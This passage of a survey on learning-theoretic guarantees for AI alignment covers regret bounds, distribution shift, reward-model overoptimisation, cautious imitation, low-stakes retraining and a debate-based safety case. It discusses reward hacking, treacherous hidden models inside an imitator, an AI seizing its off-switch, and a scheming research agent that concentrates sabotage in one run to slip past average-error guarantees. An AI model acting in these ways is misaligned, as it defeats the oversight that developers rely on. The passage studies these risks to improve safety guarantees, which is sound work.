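For linear problems like Kosoy's, their bound grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the hypothesis class, whereas the earlier one grew with its square. They also cover tasks with several steps, in which the agent moves between S states, chooses among A actions and starts afresh after H steps. After T episodes the regret is at most about

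H √(S³ A T),

leaving out constants and logarithms. An earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the new formula gives 632√T. The scale of rewards is such that V is at most 1 per episode, so the bound is vacuous until T exceeds 400,000. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

Appel and Kosoy cite a family of such tasks in which any learner's regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against V avoids this result because V is a lower standard than the best policy in hindsight.

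### The cost of computation

A regret bound is stated in rounds of experience and leaves out the computation an agent needs to choose its action in each round. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a later review of the first bandit result, Kosoy described the result as a toy test showing that learning with partial models does not require hopeless amounts of data. No efficient algorithm existed yet, and Kosoy thought this was probably because nobody had got around to finding one.

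*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) supplied one for a special case. "Robust bandits" is the newer name for imprecise bandits. The possible actions x form a ball in a space of several dimensions, as do the possible outcomes y, and the reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the action to the average outcome. These equations must not be tangent, or close to tangent, to the ball of outcomes, because near a tangent a small error in an estimated equation greatly changes which outcomes it allows.

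The simpler of their two algorithms works as follows.

1. Keep a region of the combinations of action and average outcome that seem possible so far. At first the region is very small.
2. Choose the action whose worst outcome within the region is best. If the region contains no outcome for some action, try that action first.
3. Repeat the action n times and average the outcomes. If the average lies outside the region, enlarge the region to include it. Then go back to step 2.

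The region starts too small, so it leaves out bad outcomes that the true model allows, and the algorithm's estimates are optimistic. If the average outcome falls inside the region, the action has done about as well as estimated, which was at least roughly V. If it falls outside, the agent may have earned much less, but it learns that the region is too small and enlarges it. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by a constant factor, so there are only about log n enlargements. With a suitable n, the total regret grows as T^(2/3).

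The better algorithm stops repeating an action as soon as the results are clearly inconsistent with its estimate, which reduces the regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, this lowers the main factor from 10,000 to 1,000. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak proved most of the T^(2/3) result, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement using their notes.

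The agent may never identify the true model. If the environment produces only some of the outcomes that the model permits, the agent does not learn about the others and does not need to. This is an advantage over methods that must identify the true model before they can act well.

Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. This happens if the agent distinguishes a finite list of outcomes and the model restricts their probabilities, so that the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. It also happens if the set of actions is a general polytope (a solid with flat faces) or if the equations are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even when the agent knows the true model. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is hard. The 2025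 setting includes finite lists of outcomes, so Kosoy's earlier guess that an efficient algorithm existed and only had to be written was too optimistic for the general problem.

### A first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first small working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. The agent stores a credal set as a finite list of its corner points, each with a scale and an offset, and uses the update described above. When the list contains only one point, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

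In the first test of caution, one arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison each had a prior concentrated on one pair of extreme values from these ranges, and some of these priors favour the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second. The test therefore shows that the program works but gives little evidence that it is better than a Bayesian agent.

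The second task was a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque one holds $10 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent box. Taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switched to that choice at that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

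The third task is more informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but none for whether the world was risky.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
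|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds were risky, and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But the prior has to be very wrong for the infra-Bayesian agent to have this advantage. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. If those were the settings, even a Bayesian who gave risky worlds a probability of 5 per cent would value the trapped arm, which otherwise pays better, at 0.2 per pull and the other arm at 0.3, so it would also avoid the trap.

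In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent did worse than the Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 means that the cautious agent chose the worse arm about 99 times. The Bayesian's average loss is only about 15 per run, even with a penalty of 1,000 for each run that ended in catastrophe. On these figures, the cautious agent would do better on average only if the penalty were more than about 2,600.

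Aryal and colleagues restrict their agent to problems with no lasting state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. The agent's regret still grows in proportion to T rather than √T, the rate in the theorems.

### Detail, caution and irreversible actions

One commenter on the theory accepts that agents cannot hold full models, but suspects that partial models would also need an infeasible amount of detail before an agent could do well with them. For example, a household robot that has to cook dinner could use the model "People may do anything physically possible". This is true of its owners, but the robot cannot guarantee dinner with it, because someone might always stand in front of the stove. A model that allows such a guarantee has to limit what people do, and every limit has to hold in every round. Appel and Kosoy expect partial models to be much easier to specify and learn than full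 ones in rich environments. Nobody has tested this on a realistic task, so the objection remains open. It is the most serious objection because the approach depends on useful partial models being simple enough to find.

The same commenter thinks worst-case choice is unnecessarily paranoid, and the results in mostly safe worlds show that it can lose reward. A richer class of models would reduce the problem. In the two-arm test with ranges, the agent would ignore the first arm even if it gave high rewards for a long time, because the agent had only one model, and under that model the arm could turn bad. Suppose its class also contained the model "the first arm always gives a reward of at least 0.6". A learner with low regret on every model in the class would have to earn at least about 0.6 per round whenever that model was true. As Appel and Kosoy point out, such a learner earns about as much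 as the most optimistic true model guarantees, or more. How cautious the agent is then depends on the class, but a richer class is harder to learn.

Irreversible actions, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls *traps*, are a separate difficulty. Suppose that in one world, action A leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 per round and action B to a state that gives 0, while in a second world the rewards are swapped. Over T rounds, an agent that first chooses A with probability p has an expected loss of (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. At least one of these losses is T/2 or more, so no agent has low regret in both worlds. Partial models do not change this, because the agent still has to choose before it can learn anything. The theorems above assume there are no traps. In a robust bandit, the true model guarantees V in every round whatever the agent did before,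 and the tasks with several steps restart after each episode. This is a large gap for alignment, because the mistakes people most want to prevent are irreversible.

A simple world can be hard to learn even without traps. Suppose a terminal pays a reward only after the agent enters a 30-bit password, and lets it start again after each failure. Describing this world takes little more than 30 bits, and someone who knew the password could enter it in 30 steps, but an agent that has to guess needs about 500 million attempts on average. A short description therefore does not by itself guarantee that an agent will soon do well, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to extend the simplicity assumption from prediction to action.

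Inferring good behaviour from high reward takes a further argument. One such argument is that an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on its objective, so a proof that the AI scores well would show that it leaves the switch alone. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes is sceptical of such indirect arguments in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. This one works only if seizing the switch lowers the score. In the theorems above, the score depends on what the agent does and observes, but people also care about things the agent does not observe, such as how many people have malaria. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats this as a separate unsolved problem.

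All of these results are about algorithms that store explicit models or regions and choose actions by a stated rule, not about trained neural networks. Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces anything similar to such algorithms. A developer could try to build an infra-Bayesian agent directly, but the efficient algorithm found so far handles only linear problems on balls. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution to alignment, but thought it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time.

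## Alignment guarantees and the step from training to deployment

Many of the failures that worry alignment researchers would happen in deployment, on inputs that were rare or absent in training. A theorem about training can rule out these failures only with an assumption about how deployment relates to training.

### The largest ratio

One such assumption limits how much more common any input can become. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in training, Q(x) its probability in deployment, and err(x) the chance that the system gets x wrong. The error rate in deployment is the sum of Q(x) err(x) over all inputs, which is the same as the sum of (Q(x)/P(x)) × P(x) err(x). If the ratio Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds C, then

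deployment error ≤ C × training error.

Here the training error is the error rate over the whole training distribution, not just the sampled examples. The right answer to each input must also stay the same.

Suppose fraudulent invoices from hijacked accounts made up one in 10,000 of the first office's old messages, so the staff could easily have collected 10,000 examples without seeing one. The stranger-and-link rule misses these invoices and makes no other mistakes, so its error rate is 0.01 per cent. Then thieves get better at guessing passwords, and the share rises to one in 100. C is 100, and the bound is 1 per cent, which is exactly the new error rate. But if the old distribution had contained no such invoices, C would be infinite and the bound would not limit the error rate.

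Optimisation can make C large, just as spammers can. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict how highly people would rate a response, and then train a *policy*, the system that chooses responses, to score well on it. Suppose that one kind of worthless response occurs once in 10,000 training cases, and that the optimised policy always gives it. C is then 10,000. If the reward model rates this response as perfect and makes no other mistakes, its average error on a scale from 0 to 1 is only 0.0001 in training, but 1 on the optimised policy's responses. Optimisation makes this kind of failure more likely because it favours whatever the reward model overrates.

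### Measuring the shift without labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replace the ratio with a quantity that depends on the hypothesis class. Leaving out sampling error, their main bound is

deployment error ≤ training error + G + J.

G is the largest change from training to deployment in how often any two rules in the class disagree. J is the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any single rule in the class achieves.

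The proof compares the learned rule h with the rule h* that achieves J. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree at most G more often in deployment than in training, and in training they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

Suppose the office's class contains only the stranger-and-link rule and the payment rule, which agree on every labelled message. Suppose also that they agree on all the old mail but disagree on 1 per cent of the new mail, the invoices from hijacked accounts. G is then 1 per cent. The payment rule is right on both the old and the new mail, so J is zero, and the bound for the stranger-and-link rule is again exactly 1 per cent. This time the old distribution need not contain any such invoices.

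The office can estimate G from unlabelled messages, but a realistic class requires many of them. For a points system on all twenty features, estimating G with 10,000 messages from each period adds about 82 percentage points to the bound at 99 per cent confidence. Using a million from each period still adds about ten points.

J is harder to check, because it depends on the correct labels in deployment. Suppose a supplier's invoices make up 5 per cent of the mail. A thief takes over the supplier's account and replaces them with fraudulent ones that match them on all twenty features. Each description is as common as before, so G is zero. But every rule is wrong about these invoices either before or after the theft, so J is at least 5 per cent. Ben-David and colleagues openly assume that some rule does well in both settings, since otherwise training on one cannot be expected to produce a good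 rule for the other.

For a large neural network, J might well be small, since some setting of the weights probably behaves well in both training and deployment, but G can be large. A class flexible enough to fit any labels contains pairs of networks that agree on all the training inputs and disagree on every new one, so if all the deployment inputs are new, G is 100 per cent. To be useful for networks, the bound would have to take into account which functions training actually finds.

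### When a good reward model produces a bad policy

The overrated response shows that a low average error does not guarantee a good policy. A high average error can also be harmless, as when a reward model adds two points to every response to a prompt and the best response still comes first. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts the average for each prompt before measuring the error. It then uses assumptions about *coverage*, meaning how well the training data represent the relevant responses, to bound regret in terms of the remaining error.

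The basic argument is short. Let r be the true reward and f the reward model's score, and suppose that the policy always chooses the response with the highest score. The chosen response scores at least as high as the truly best one, so

r(best) − r(chosen) ≤ [r(best) − f(best)] + [f(chosen) − r(chosen)].

The first bracket is large only if the model underrates the best response, and the second only if it overrates the chosen one. On average, each is at most the model's average training error multiplied by a ratio like C. Regret is therefore low if training error is low and the training data include enough of both the best and the chosen responses. Developers might know something about the first ratio, but the second depends on which responses the optimiser finds.

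*Pessimism* removes the second ratio from the bound. The learner subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, roughly proportional to 1/√n, from the estimated reward of an action it has seen n times. Suppose an action seen once has an estimated reward of 1.0, and one seen 5,000 times has 0.7. If the allowance is exactly 1/√n, they score 0 and 0.686, so the learner chooses the familiar action.

According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), theorists used to assume that the data cover every policy, but have gradually weakened this to coverage of a single good one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with showing that the weaker condition is sufficient and necessary. If C* is the largest ratio for the best policy, the number of examples that suffices grows in proportion to C*.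 If C* is infinite, no algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the data. A strategy that nobody has tried has an infinite ratio, so this seriously limits training a system to surpass its examples.

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. In *Best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. A response can be picked only if it is among the N, so no response becomes more than N times as likely. With N = 10, the overrated response appears about 0.1 per cent of the time, but with N = 10,000 it appears 63 per cent of the time. A small N also makes good responses less likely to appear. Ten attempts will produce an excellent response that occurs once in 1,000 only about 1 per cent of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-chosen N can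 be optimal under strict coverage conditions, but that a large N leads to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what people want.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same problem in a traffic system, where the policy that exploits a flawed reward stops cars indefinitely on on-ramps. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between the flawed reward (the *proxy*) and the true one breaks down there. The paper proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. For a single decision it has the form

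true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r.

Both gains are in standard deviations under the original policy, r is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy, and χ² is the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. The best of ten responses gains 1.54 standard deviations on the proxy, which guarantees a true gain of at least 0.71. The best of 100 gains 2.51 on the proxy but does not guarantee any true improvement, because the penalty has grown to 3.06.

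Continuing to collect human feedback can help. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) studies policies that keep collecting human preferences and never make any response more than e^(2ηB) times as likely as it was originally, where B limits the size of the rewards and η sets how strongly the policy follows them. Under the paper's conditions, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process runs. The cap on how much likelier a response can become is about 7 times when ηB is 1 but about 22,000 times when ηB is 5, so the protection weakens as developers optimise harder.

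### An imitator that asks for help

A system that imitates a trustworthy person has no reward model to exploit, but one early mistake can lead it into situations where it has learned nothing, and there it may make more mistakes. For a simple imitator that errs in a fraction ε of the demonstrator's situations, Ross and Bagnell's bound on errors over T actions is T²ε. With ε = 1/10,000 and T = 100, the bound is one error per run, compared with an average of 0.01 errors over 100 decisions in the demonstrator's own situations.

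*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) deals with the step from training to deployment by never ending the training. In earlier theory, the imitator could start again after each run, but in this paper it cannot.

1. Keep a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a probability, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.
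2. Select the most probable models. A parameter α determines how improbable a model can be and still count.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any selected model gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. With whatever probability is left over, let the demonstrator choose.

Suppose one model gives "pay the invoice" a probability of 90 per cent and "phone the supplier" 10 per cent, while another gives them 60 and 40 per cent. The imitator pays with a probability of 60 per cent, phones with 10 per cent and asks for help with 30 per cent.

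If the true model is among those selected, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When we include the actions it asks about, each action is at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator, where q is the probability of asking. A disaster that requires something the demonstrator would never do therefore cannot happen. For other disasters, the factors multiply over time. If the values of q never add up to more than 5, no course of events becomes more than e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. This requires an environment that responds the same way whoever chose the action.

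Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's requests for help become rare and that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is always among those selected, where w is the true model's initial probability. They also prove that an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator. These results don't require a limit on how much situations may change, because the imitator asks for help when its plausible models disagree about a new situation.

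The bounds in the theorems are very weak, though. The expected sum of q³ over the imitator's lifetime is at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions. In a toy example, the imitator chooses restaurants for a travel agency's clients. It has 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator, 17 actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start out equally likely, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the example lasts only 32,768 steps. In 20 simulations, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times and no client left the agency. The method worked far better than the theorem guarantees, but its designers had made the example to fit the method.

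The theorems also assume realisability, which means that the demonstrator's true policy has to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption and the choice of α as the main weaknesses of their results, and concede that a computer model of a real demonstrator will always be somewhat wrong. They think a good approximation might be enough, but have not proved it.

### The dispute over the imitation result

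Cohen announced the work in a post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training does not produce a system with a different goal of its own. A model of the demonstrator could contain such a system, which would predict correctly until a wrong prediction served its goal. If the true model disagrees with that wrong prediction, the imitator asks for help, so the result limits what the hidden system can accomplish. Cohen does not claim in the post that this will be easy to achieve in practice.

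One commenter objected that help could be needed far too often. In the commenter's example, there are N equally likely models, one of which is correct, and N dangerous decisions. On each decision, a different model predicts that the action favored under all the others would be catastrophic. The imitator cannot determine which model is correct, so it has to request help every time. The number of requests then grows as 1/w, and for a model of a human, w could be astronomically small. Cohen agreed about the worst case but found it implausible, since most wrong models would make ordinary mistakes early and be ruled out.

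Kosoy replied with an algorithm for a simplified case with two actions and deterministic models. Suppose the treacherous models have a combined initial probability of at most ε, and the true model has at least δ. The algorithm acts alone if the remaining models for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε, or if all of them agree, and otherwise it asks. At first each request eliminates about half of the remaining probability, and later each one eliminates at least one model, so the number of requests is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at one in a million and δ at one in a billion, that is about 1,000 requests instead of a billion. The commenter accepted this for deterministic models, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The result thus depends on an assumption about the prior probability of treacherous models relative to the true one, and nobody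 has shown how to check it.

Another commenter, who helped introduce the term "inner alignment", thought the main weakness was the gap between Bayesian learning and deep learning. The imitator is safe because it keeps many models and acts only where they agree. Gradient descent is a local search that produces one network, with no comparable error bound. Training several networks may not help, because networks trained the same way tend to behave alike.

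Kosoy did not see such a sharp divide, and expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian learning. She proposed training a network on artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior, rewarding it for good predictions and for asking when unsure. If the real world is also, in effect, a draw from that prior, the network cannot distinguish deployment from training and has no particular opportunity to misbehave. Her critic answered that any useful system would know when it had been deployed, since it could, for example, learn the year from internet text. Kosoy took this as an objection to realisability, not to deep learning. The critic agreed that, on her definition, the difficulty lay with realisability, but seriously questioned whether such an assumption could apply in practice.

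The theorem would not cover a developer who keeps a single network and discards the alternatives, even if the true demonstrator were on the list. Separately, a perfect Bayesian imitator could still fail if the list left out the true demonstrator. Kosoy is right that realisability would matter a great deal in her proposal, but the network would also have to come close to the best possible performance in training, and her argument does not show that gradient descent would achieve this.

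### Training that continues after deployment

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) tries to avoid predicting future data at all. A situation is *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can then let the system make mistakes on new inputs, add those inputs to the training data and retrain before serious harm occurs. If ρ is the most that any one decision can cost and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can train on its result, the goal is to lose no more than about

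ρ k √T

over T decisions, compared with an aligned system. If each decision can cost at most $100, a million decisions put up to $100 million at risk. With a delay of ten decisions and leaving out constants, the formula gives a loss of $1 million. With a delay of 1,000 it gives the whole $100 million, so the guarantee is worth something only when T is much larger than k².

Unlike Hedge's regret bound, Christiano's argument accounts for how a decision changes later inputs. He values each decision by the expected utility if the system makes that decision and is aligned ever after. Measured this way, the losses from individual decisions add up to the total shortfall. However, nobody can calculate these values exactly, because the consequences of a decision may take years to appear. The √T bound for gradient descent also applies only to convex losses, in which every downhill path leads to the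 lowest point, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. Christiano expects a similar bound relative to the best model that training can find, but he argues for it only informally.

Retraining replaces the assumption about future inputs with the assumptions that people can evaluate the system's actual decisions, that developers can retrain it quickly enough, and that it cannot corrupt the training or seize resources in the meantime. Christiano does not claim that such a world would be safe. If people cannot understand what the system is doing, the situation could deteriorate through many small steps.

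The argument fails where a single error is catastrophic. An error rate of one in 10,000 means about 100 errors in a million decisions. If each costs $100, a company might accept the $10,000 total. If any of them could release a dangerous pathogen, learning from the first one would come too late. To keep the chance of any error in a million decisions below 1 per cent, the error rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

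One reader of the post later wrote that existing techniques had more or less solved the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. Even if that is right, the problem of abrupt and irreversible failures remains unsolved.

### A safety case based on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one to show how a low-stakes argument might work for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

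They train the agent through *debate*. One copy of the model breaks its answer into smaller claims, another estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and a model of human judgement decides the outcome. The safety case argues that training reaches an approximate equilibrium of this game, that models in such an equilibrium are wrong in at most a small share of cases, that the error rate stays low during deployment, and that so few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Several of its premises concern data:

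- Human judgements, and the model that simulates them, must reward correct answers reliably on the questions that actually arise. Random mistakes average out in training, but systematic ones do not. Researchers can measure human accuracy in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but it may be different in research planning.
- The model must explore well enough in training. A model that avoids certain successful arguments produces no data on them, and training cannot reinforce what never occurs.
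- Retraining during deployment must be frequent enough to stop the error rate from drifting upward, and must reach every copy of the model.
- Each run must be isolated from the others, so that errors cannot build up from one run to the next.

The exploration premise is a coverage condition like the one for the best policy above, but it is harder to satisfy because the model generates its own training data and might deliberately leave something out. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to obtain robust exploration guarantees and call this a major gap.

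If debate training leaves an error rate of ε′, their bound on the total loss is about ρk√T + ρε′T. Christiano's version lacks the second term, which grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. If ε′ is one in 10,000, a million decisions can add 100 times the largest loss from a single decision, however quickly the developers retrain.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every remaining error and argue that successful sabotage would take many of them. Suppose a run involves 10,000 actions, the error rate is one in 10,000 and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors occur independently, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a scheming model could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take ten bad actions in the tenth, with the same average error rate. The argument therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which is much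 harder to establish than a limit on the average.

The developers would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If each debate independently missed a flaw one time in ten, all five of five debates would miss it one time in 100,000. That calculation fails if the flaw exploits a bias that all the simulated judges share. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for alignment along these lines. They offer the sketch mainly to find out which evidence is missing.

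*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. Those industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system. The debate sketch partly answers this criticism by including retraining after deployment. But its premises about human judgement and possible sabotage could become false as the agent's abilities grow, so a developer would have to keep checking them.

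### What a funder asks for

AISI discusses several of these gaps in its learning-theory agenda. It notes that retraining gives only an average guarantee, and asks how to maintain a proven error rate after deployment and how to restrict what a system can do when it still errs. For high-stakes uses, it asks whether something like online training could work on candidate actions before the system carries one out. Buhl and colleagues suggest the same idea, which would let developers catch some errors before they have consequences but would not help with a harmful action that the judges approve.

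For reward models, AISI asks when the available data are enough to determine what people really value. Where they are not, it would accept a lower and an upper limit on the true reward, if the limits are close enough to rule out catastrophic actions. This fits the pessimistic methods above, which need only a lower limit. AISI also asks for a way to separate the parts of a training step that improve true utility from those that only raise the reward model's score.

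The agenda's goal is to prove guarantees for agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, so that the proofs apply to real systems instead of idealised ones such as Solomonoff's learner. One proposed route is a prior over world models that favours simple ones and allows a computer to find the best plan in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. The time limit matters because a computable method can still be far too slow to run. This could be true of Cohen's imitator, which becomes computable if its list contains only fast programs.

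Perhaps the most ambitious request is for an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T even when the world contains irreversible traps and the true environment lies outside the hypothesis class. The earlier example of two worlds with opposite traps proves that no agent can achieve this in general if it must act before learning anything. A positive result must therefore restrict the traps or give the agent some way to learn about them safely. AISI also asks whether agents could decline unsafe tasks while keeping their regret bounded. Cohen's imitator, which hands such decisions to a demonstrator, is one model of how they might do so. That approach requires a demonstrator who already knows how to avoid the traps, and there may be no such person when an agent does research that its human supervisors do not understand.

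## Testing whether an assumption about data holds

Every guarantee described so far depends on some assumption, so a developer who relies on a guarantee needs to know whether its assumption is true. Some algorithms can test an assumption on the data they receive before giving any guarantee.

### A learner that checks its own assumption

Theorists call the offices' points systems *halfspaces*. The agnostic guarantee for halfspaces holds for every distribution, but according to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), finding a rule that meets it is computationally intractable without an assumption about the inputs. If the n features follow a standard Gaussian (independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1), a known algorithm needs only about n^(1/ε²) steps, leaving out logarithms in the exponent. The assumption therefore saves computation, which *Relatively Smart*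 (2026) describes as the main concern of this literature. If the inputs are not Gaussian, the algorithm still returns a rule, but the rule may be much worse than the best halfspace.

A test on fresh examples does not reveal this. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the learned rule gets 25 per cent of fresh examples wrong. There may be an almost perfect halfspace that the learner missed because the inputs were not Gaussian. Or the inputs may be Gaussian and every halfspace may get at least 24 per cent wrong.

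Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, therefore pair the learner with a tester that accepts or rejects the data. The pair must meet two requirements:

- Whatever the distribution, the tester is unlikely to accept if the learner would return a rule more than ε worse than the best in the class.
- If the inputs satisfy the assumption, the tester is likely to accept.

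The tester may accept data that violate the assumption, as long as the learner still succeeds on them. Without this allowance the task would be impossible, because no finite sample can confirm that a distribution is close to Gaussian by the usual measure of distance.

The tester checks *moments*, which are averages of products of the features. Under the standard Gaussian, a feature x averages 0, x² averages 1 and x⁴ averages 3. A feature that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability matches the first two averages, but its fourth power averages 1, so a test of fourth moments would reject it.

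1. Reject the data if any feature takes extreme values too often. Otherwise discard the few examples that contain them.
2. On fresh examples, compute the average of every product of up to Δ features, where a feature may appear more than once. Reject if any average differs from its Gaussian value by more than a tiny tolerance.
3. If the data pass, fit a polynomial of limited degree to the labels and use a cut-off to turn its output into "yes" or "no".

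Matching moments ensure that, in any direction, few examples lie very far out and few lie in any narrow strip. A polynomial cannot jump from "no" to "yes" at a threshold as a halfspace does, but some polynomial approximates the halfspace well except far out and in a narrow strip around the threshold. Few examples lie in those regions, so this polynomial closely matches the best halfspace on the data as a whole. The proof uses only these two properties of the data, so the guarantee holds for any data that pass the test, whether or not they are Gaussian.

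The test requires an enormous amount of computation. The published formula sets Δ to (1/ε⁴) ln⁴(1/ε), which is about 281,000 for ε = 0.1. With twenty features, the tester would have to average more than 10^90 products. Later work reduced the exponent in the running time from about 1/ε⁴ to about 1/ε², which matches the exponent for learning without a test.

For some classes, testing is much harder than learning. One example is the class of convex regions, which contain the line segment between any two of their points. Under a Gaussian in n dimensions, an algorithm can learn convex regions in time exponential in roughly √n, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that a tester and learner together need time exponential in n. Their proof replaces the Gaussian with a fixed list of points drawn from it. A tester that sees only a small part of the list cannot distinguish it from the Gaussian, so it has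 to accept. But in high dimensions, hardly any of the points lie inside the region enclosed by the others, so for almost any subset of the list, some convex region contains exactly those points and no others on the list. The labels the learner has seen therefore reveal almost nothing about the labels of the remaining points.

Checking the inputs does not provide the kind of assumption Shah asked for. If the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are coin flips, the data pass the test and the learner is wrong half the time, but the guarantee still holds because every halfspace is also wrong half the time. The random-label argument requires an assumption about how labels relate to inputs, and this tester checks only the inputs.

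### Checking for a change in the inputs

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, apply the idea to the step from training to deployment. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from deployment. It either rejects or returns a rule with an error rate of at most ε in deployment, and it must return a rule if the two sets of inputs have the same distribution. The error bound holds for any distribution of deployment inputs, but the training inputs must follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, and one rule in the class must label both training and deployment inputs correctly.

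One method compares the moments of the training data with those of the deployment data. If two polynomials nearly agree on the training data, their squared difference is small on average. This squared difference is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the data. If the moments match in deployment, the polynomials nearly agree there too.

Another method uses the training data to narrow down the possible rules, then counts the deployment inputs on which the remaining rules disagree. At the first office, both the stranger-and-link rule and the payment rule fit the old mail. If they disagreed on 1 per cent of the new mail and ε were 0.5 per cent, a learner using this method would reject.

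The earlier bound of Ben-David and colleagues also measures disagreement between rules, but every known algorithm for computing it takes exponential time, even for halfspaces. Klivans and colleagues avoid that computation by letting the learner reject. For a single halfspace and d Gaussian features, their method runs in time of about d^(log(1/ε)). For rules that require ℓ halfspaces to agree, the exponent is about ℓ⁶/ε². With ten halfspaces and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

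If no rule is perfect in both settings, the guarantee weakens in proportion to J, the smallest combined error that any single rule has across the two settings. Klivans and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Because J cannot be determined from unlabelled data, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that labels depend on inputs in the same way before and after the shift. That assumption is false in the earlier example of the copied supplier invoices.

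### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that abstains on individual inputs. This avoids wastefully rejecting a whole month's mail because 1 per cent of it is unfamiliar. The algorithm, Rejectron, works on a batch of new inputs.

1. Train a rule h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rival rule in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs the algorithm has not yet set aside.
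3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two rules disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, and use h on the rest.

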